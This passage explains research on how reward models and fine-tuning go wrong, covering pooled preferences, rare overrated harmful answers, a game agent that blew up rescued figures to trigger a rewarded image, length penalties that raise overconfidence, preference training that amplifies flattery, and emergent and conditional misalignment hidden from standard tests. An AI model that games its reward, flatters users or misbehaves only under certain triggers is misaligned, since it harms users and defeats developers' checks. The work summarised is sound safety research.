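A tactful reply may be a sensible compromise, but pooling doesn't guarantee one, because it ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 to each of the others. Showing it to everyone would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per user on average. But 80% of users prefer other content, so the reward model scores the grant information lower by ln(4), or about 1.4. The formula treats the split as a mild preference shared by everyone, although it comes from two groups with opposite needs.

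Pooling comparisons also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants blunt replies can help those replies win by voting against tactful ones, even when the alternative is a vague reply the rater likes less.

### Rare answers with badly wrong scores

With limited data, the reward model will also make errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) investigates how small these errors must be for the resulting policy to be good. It measures error as the average gap between the learned and true scores on cases like those in the training data. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The paper calls the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

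A low enough error provably guarantees low regret, as long as every possible case has some chance of appearing in the data. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a very bad policy.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose an AI system's answers to a prompt come in three kinds:

| Answer | Share of the data | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
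| Helpful | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Dull | 9.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, in an odd style | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model's average error is 0.0001 × 1.1 = 0.00011. If the developers tested it on 1,000 random answers, they would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. But a policy that maximizes the learned score will write the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1.

The reward model will score the harmful answer above the helpful one only if it overrates the harmful answer by at least 1, which adds at least 0.0001 to the average error. An error below 0.0001 therefore guarantees that the policy won't prefer the harmful answer. But this threshold equals the harmful answer's share of the data, so if the answer were a thousand times rarer, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller to give the same guarantee. The general guarantee that Fluri and colleagues proved also depends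 on the probability of the rarest case, which is tiny for a language model.

In an online summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. There are too many possible styles like this for developers to cover them all well. If there are 10,000, at least one must make up no more than 0.01% of the data, however developers collect it.

Developers usually penalize a policy for moving too far from the original model, which discourages rare answers. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.1 and the data shares as the original probabilities, a harmful answer with a learned score of 1.1 would remain very rare. With a learned score of 2.2, the policy would write it about 95% of the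 time. The reward model's average error would still be only 0.00022.

Making the harmful answer ten times rarer would raise the score it needs by only 0.23 but cut its contribution to the average error almost tenfold. So the penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues proved this in general for harmful answers that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to write.

Like Gold's proof, this is a worst-case argument. It shows that a reward model with low error can have such a flaw, not that training is likely to produce one. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may well recognize that an answer is harmful even when it contains emojis. Fluri acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mismatch. But policy training searches for high scores, so a single serious flaw may be enough to cause a failure.

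Children's errors don't grow in this way. A child who thinks that tapirs are dogs will make the mistake only when a tapir comes up, so a rare error stays rare. Children want approval too, but they mostly talk about what they see and want, and they don't try thousands of strange sentences to find the one that pleases their parents most. Training a policy against a reward model is much closer to that kind of search, and it can turn an error about one answer in 10,000 into the system's usual behaviour. Children's success in reaching adult concepts with little correction is therefore little reassurance about AI systems trained this way.

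### Choosing safely among the candidates

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the truth. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward function that fits and making the choice whose worst possible loss across them is smallest.

In the example with three actions, suppose b is worth 5 and all values lie between 0 and 8. Choosing a or c could be 8 points worse than choosing the best action. Choosing b can be at most 3 points worse, so the cautious learner chooses b. This avoids the disaster but gives up 3 points, because c was in fact the best action.

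Developers can also use the worst possible loss to judge whether they have enough feedback. In a simulation, Lazzati and Metelli used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one policy to another. The candidates' values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary candidate. But the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish which policy the person preferred.

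The method assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. The algorithm treats each comparison as error-free, so one mistaken choice could rule out the true reward function. It also needs limits on the possible rewards, since the worst loss could otherwise be infinite. The algorithm only estimates preferences between two given policies, and the data it needs grows with the number of situations and actions, which is astronomically large for a system that writes text.

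Siththaranjan and colleagues apply similar caution to hidden context. Their reward model estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which shows where raters' standards may conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. Marking down answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a system's safety training. However, such a rule could also mark down an answer that most people dislike but a few badly need.

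### Feedback that separates the candidates

Developers can also try to reduce the ambiguity itself. Skalse and colleagues proved that if each of two kinds of feedback rules out some goals that the other doesn't, combining them leaves fewer possible goals than using either alone. But most of the kinds they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting feedback in several environments. The learner also needs an accurate model of how people produce each kind of feedback, or it may draw conflicting conclusions from different kinds.

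When a rater can't tell a from c, one full inspection of what the agent did would help more than a million further comparisons. But full inspections take time and expertise, which is usually why raters see only part of the behaviour. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few full inspections with many partial ones. They also suggest letting raters question the agent about what it did, though this works only if its answers are truthful.

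Choosing the right comparison can be just as useful. In the example from Knox and colleagues, comparing outcomes couldn't show whether the gamble was worth taking. If raters compared the gamble with the safe action instead, a single error-free choice would show whether the prize was 11 or 9. This assumes that people weigh the odds correctly, which they often don't.

To find flaws like the overrated harmful answer, developers can ask people to compare the answers the policy currently writes most often. An answer that was one in 10,000 in the original data would then fill most of the next batch, and raters would almost certainly notice it. But every round takes more of the raters' time, and Ye and Benton's policy soon found new flaws after each update. If the reward model learned about each odd style separately, removing 10,000 of them could take thousands of rounds. It would take far fewer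 if the reward model generalized from one style to the rest, which again depends on its inductive bias. This method also doesn't work for harm that raters can't recognize.

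## What happens when a trained system's error is corrected

When a flaw in a reward model causes a policy to behave badly and people correct the behaviour, the system may learn the concept they had in mind, or it may drop only the behaviour they pointed out. The error may also turn up somewhere else. People who check only the behaviour they corrected can't tell these outcomes apart.

In an early example of such an error, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run right because the coin was always on the right. Moving the coin exposed the mistake but didn't show what the agent would have learned from a correction. A newer game does show this, at least for one small system.

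### A reward model that watched the score bar

In 2026 the researcher Stuart Armstrong built a game called "Humans". Small figures enter from the left of the screen, and the player has to get them off the right side before they expire. One key makes the front figure drill through the obstacle ahead. Another makes it explode, which clears nearby obstacles but kills the figure and any others close to it. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar, and each explosion displays a large yellow frowny face to remind the player that it was a mistake.

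Armstrong trained a reward model to recognize rescues, using recordings of a person playing well. The model was almost perfectly accurate on recordings outside its training set. But on edited frames, it seldom reacted to a rescue if the bar didn't grow, and it often reacted to a growing bar when nobody had been rescued. It had mostly learned to detect the bar's growth, which is a simpler concept than a person walking to safety.

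Armstrong then trained an agent to maximize the reward model's score. The frowny face, a warning meant for human players, covered the area around the bar in yellow, and the reward model scored that image even higher than a real rescue. So the agent learned to blow up the humans as fast as it could to make the face appear.

The correction was automatic. A program compared the high-scoring frames from the agent's play with those from the human recordings, and a classifier could immediately tell them apart. This suggested an error, although an agent that had found a better way to rescue people might also have produced unfamiliar frames. The program retrained the reward model with the agent's high-scoring frames as negative examples. An agent trained on the retrained model drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy, and almost always saved the humans.

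Armstrong also tried using both reward models, since the program couldn't determine which was right. Using the lower of their two scores worked about as well as using the corrected model alone, which supports the cautious approach of Lazzati and Metelli. Adding the two scores with equal weight gave erratic results, because one model rewarded explosions and the other rescues.

### Forty frames with a frozen bar

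A reader reran the experiment and posted the results in the comments. The negative examples had stopped the explosions, but the reward model still relied on the bar. When the bar grew without a rescue, the model's response was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it. When someone reached safety but the bar stayed frozen, the response was close to zero both times. The reader tried various numbers of negative examples, up to the original 720, and found the same pattern.

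The negative examples came from the agent's own play, where the bar grows with every rescue. They couldn't separate the intended concept from a slightly modified version of the wrong one:

| What happens | "Someone is rescued" | "The bar grows and there is no frowny face" | Occurs in play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explosion with frowny face | No | No | Yes |
| Rescue with a frozen bar | Yes | No | Never |
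| Bar grows without a rescue | No | Yes | Never |

The reader then edited some of the rescues so that the bar stayed frozen, and labelled them as positive examples. Training on as few as 40 of these frames raised the model's response to such rescues above zero on levels it hadn't trained on. Its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191.

That second change is more surprising, because no growing bar without a rescue was labeled as wrong. The edited frames show that a rescue doesn't need the bar, but "someone is rescued or the bar grows" still fits every label. Presumably the model relied less on the bar because it now had to recognize rescues anyway, and the bar added little. If so, the correction depended on the model's inductive bias as well as the new examples.

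This is one toy system, and the reader reported how the reward model responded to edited frames but not how well agents played afterwards. In the original game the remaining error is harmless, since the bar and the rescues always go together. It would matter if the bar broke or if an agent found a way to lengthen it directly. The better correction also required someone to suspect the bar. That is easy in a game with a handful of objects on the screen, but harder with a language model's answers, which vary in far more ways.

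### Shorter answers that sounded more certain

Reward models for language models often favour long answers, and developers often respond by penalizing length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else this changes. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the score

corrected score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the results changed as follows:

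| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident while getting more answers wrong. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the training had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm.

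Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. A model that drops "I'm not certain, but" therefore scores higher for both brevity and confidence. This accounts for the added confidence better than for the lost accuracy, which might also come from the model having less room to work out an answer.

The pressure to be brief could also encourage flattery, although the penalty had no significant effect on flattery in the training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 of eight models' answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

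### Why a fixed test can't confirm a cure

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can show whether the correction will work, even if the developers know the true value of every answer in it.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for length and 3 for unwarranted confidence, and the developers remove the first bias:

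| Answer | True value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but padded | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Accurate and short | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overconfident and short | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two companies use this reward model. Each starts with a language model that writes padded answers half the time. The first company's model writes short, accurate answers 49% of the time and overconfident ones 1% of the time, and these two percentages are swapped for the second company's model. Both companies use the standard penalty for moving away from the original model, at a strength of 0.25.

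Before the correction, both companies' policies almost always write padded answers, worth 2 each. After it, the first company's policy writes short, accurate answers 96% of the time, and the average value of its answers rises to 2.9. The second company's policy writes overconfident answers 96% of the time, and its average falls to 0.1. Both companies have the same test set, reward model and true values, so they get the same scores from any test calculated from these. The test can show that the reward model overrates overconfident answers, but not whether a policy will write them.

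The proof constructs four starting models, each with a different outcome. In the first, the correction works. In the second, quality improves overall but a different bias grows. Quality falls in the other two, with a new bias in one and because the correction went too far in the other. As with the error-regret mismatch, the difficulty arises because the trained policy determines which answers are written.

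The missing evidence therefore has to come from trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing the policies trained before and after a correction, provided they measure both true quality and the other biases. They recommend using at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery. Even if the comparison finds no problems, it covers only the biases that developers chose to measure. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers who could easily get one would have little need for a reward model.

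None of the 30 published correction methods surveyed was shown to improve a policy's answers without shifting the error to another bias. For five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the quality of a policy's answers, but their developers didn't track enough other biases to rule out a shifted error. The remaining 13 had no measurement of the policy's true quality. Where this evidence is missing, the published results don't show whether the method failed.

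One of the re-tests shows that a standard check for length bias can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts, a method for removing the bias cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the link between length and score was stronger than before.

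### How preference training amplifies flattery

Flattery, or sycophancy, includes agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it more common. In the simplest case, the reward model scores every agreeing answer higher than every correcting answer by the same gap. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap),

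where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. A model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, with a gap of 1, will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. A model that never agrees has nothing to amplify, and a negative gap makes flattery rarer.

To see how common positive gaps are, the researchers took many questions that contained a user's mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, public reward models had a positive gap, meaning they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

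The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is learned from raters' choices, but it can favour the kind of answer they choose less often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gap is 0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average. A few near-unanimous judgements can outweigh many closely split ones, which is encouraging for sparse feedback. However, the calculation assumes unlimited data, and strong optimization depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average.

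Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery, which in the example above equals the gap of 1. Of all the policies that meet this condition, theirs stays closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it relies on a detector of agreement. People often imply agreement by what they leave out, and a policy could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

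#### Hiding the bias from the reward model

Another approach is to try to keep the biased feature out of the reward model altogether. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) first uses a separate network to compress each answer into two sets of hidden variables. One set may vary with a marker of the bias, such as length. The reward model receives only the other set, which must be statistically independent of that marker.

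This method can provably recover everything in an answer that is unrelated to the marker, if the biased variables change enough when the marker does. But developers may want to keep some of what is related to the marker. For example, if the marker is length and longer answers are often more thorough, the method would also remove at least some of the thoroughness.

In one test, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to training answers so that the phrase usually appeared in the preferred answer. They then weakened this link in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 50% for guessing. They didn't train a policy with this reward model, so we can't tell from this test whether the bias would have moved elsewhere.

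Without a marker, the guarantee depends on differences between raters. Every rater must care about all the qualities that matter, and no bias may be common to them all, because a shared bias would be indistinguishable from a shared value. The second condition looks doubtful if, as Xing argues, people short of time generally fall back on fluency, length and confidence.

### Bad advice that changes the whole model

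The errors so far came from flaws in a reward, but a language model can also learn an unintended concept directly from examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

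The effect varies a lot between experiments. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before training on bad advice and over 40% of the time after. The harm was most common on questions about safety but extended to everyday personal advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It also found that the models learned the narrow task first, so stopping training early usually avoided the wider harm.

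Examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers to everyone". The second concept goes far beyond the examples, yet it seems easier to learn. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which models learned the narrow concept only when training included an added penalty for departing from the original model. The broad solution was more stable and efficient.

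One possible reason is that the model already has a harmful character to draw on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before the bad training. Blocking it during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the identified pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model. The result fits the idea from Marks and colleagues that training selects among characters a model has already learned, which here makes the wrong generalization easier.

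### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

A developer who finds harmful examples in the training data will probably want to delete them. Epifano compared this with correcting them. The training data for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct consisted of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another model rewrite the answers to be accurate, with a similar length and tone. The resulting models then answered 56 general questions 20 times each, and an AI judge counted the harmful answers. With the data untouched, 28.5% were harmful. The other results, averaged over three training runs, were:

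| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The advantage of correction was statistically clear at 25% and 50% but not at 10%. At 25%, it also appeared with a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and with bad financial advice.

Deleting an example gives the model no evidence that the example was wrong. The remaining medical examples are all still bad, so they fit the unintended concept as well as before. A corrected example shows a good answer in a situation where the unintended concept predicts a bad one. The 40 edited frames in Armstrong's game similarly separated the bar from the rescues, whereas the two still appeared together in the frowny-face examples.

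The comparison was somewhat unfair to deletion, however, because every model trained for the same number of steps, and models with shortened datasets repeated some examples. Deleting half the bad examples therefore reduced the amount of bad advice in training by only about a third, while correcting half reduced it by half.

Epifano ran a control that removes this difference by deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, about midway between the rates for deletion and correction. So part of the benefit comes from having more good medical answers, and part seems to come from correcting the answers to the original questions. A second set of three runs confirmed the effect of more good answers but left the effect of correcting the original ones uncertain.

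Other controls varied the content of the replacements. Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice gave a rate of 29.6%, no better than leaving them unchanged. Using good answers supplied with the original dataset as replacements gave 25.1%, close to the 24.8% from the rewriter's answers. These results suggest that accurate content matters more than new wording, although the first comparison wasn't conclusive with three runs.

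#### Why corrections on other subjects helped

Correct answers lowered the rate even when they weren't about medicine. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added model-written answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets, which brought the rate down to 21.8%. Asking the model that wrote these answers to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference.

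The bad examples may have taught the model both to get medical questions wrong and to be a harmful assistant. A good answer about bicycles is evidence against the second lesson but has no bearing on the first. Consistent with this, adding careful answers on subjects like bicycles, without deleting anything, reduced harmful answers to 22.7% but barely improved the medical advice. Correcting the medical examples both reduced harmful answers and improved the medical advice.

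But answers that people had written and accepted on the same subjects gave a rate of 26.3%, about the same as deletion alone. If only correctness mattered, these answers should have helped too. The model-written answers may have been more accurate, or their style may be closer to a helpful assistant's and so bring back that character more strongly.

Answer length may also influence the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to correct a misaligned model with just 40 examples of good financial advice, but those answers were much longer than the bad ones. Most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Epifano's rewriter was instructed to stay within 25% of the original length, so a length difference is less likely to explain the medical results.

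### Repair after training, and what it leaves behind

Epifano also tried to repair models that had already learned from all the bad advice. A short round of training on 1,712 corrected medical examples reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, and training on ordinary chats of similar length reduced it to 14.9%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) also found that most kinds of good data worked, even when the data was only loosely related to the bad data. But Epifano's repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the original model.

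It is unclear how much of the harmful behaviour correction removes and how much it only hides. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions. Its suggestions were also safe when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its suggestions were harmful. The model had learned from the harmless recipes to limit its harmful behaviour to prompts related to fish.

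The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chats. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were harmful. When they asked it to write its answers inside Python code, the rate was 22.3%. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have concluded that the chats had prevented the problem.

Giving a legitimate reason for the bad examples didn't fully solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but when the user mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were harmful. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

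Repair after training worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, only 0.41% of its answers inside Python code were harmful. That was still about ten times its rate on the standard questions, and the original model gave no harmful answers in either case.

Epifano didn't test the corrected models for hidden misalignment of this kind. The most informative test questions would resemble the bad training examples but not be about medicine, such as a worried parent asking for advice about a child's school. If correction changed the model's general character, its answers to these questions should be as safe as its other answers, but if the model only learned when to behave well, more of them should be harmful.
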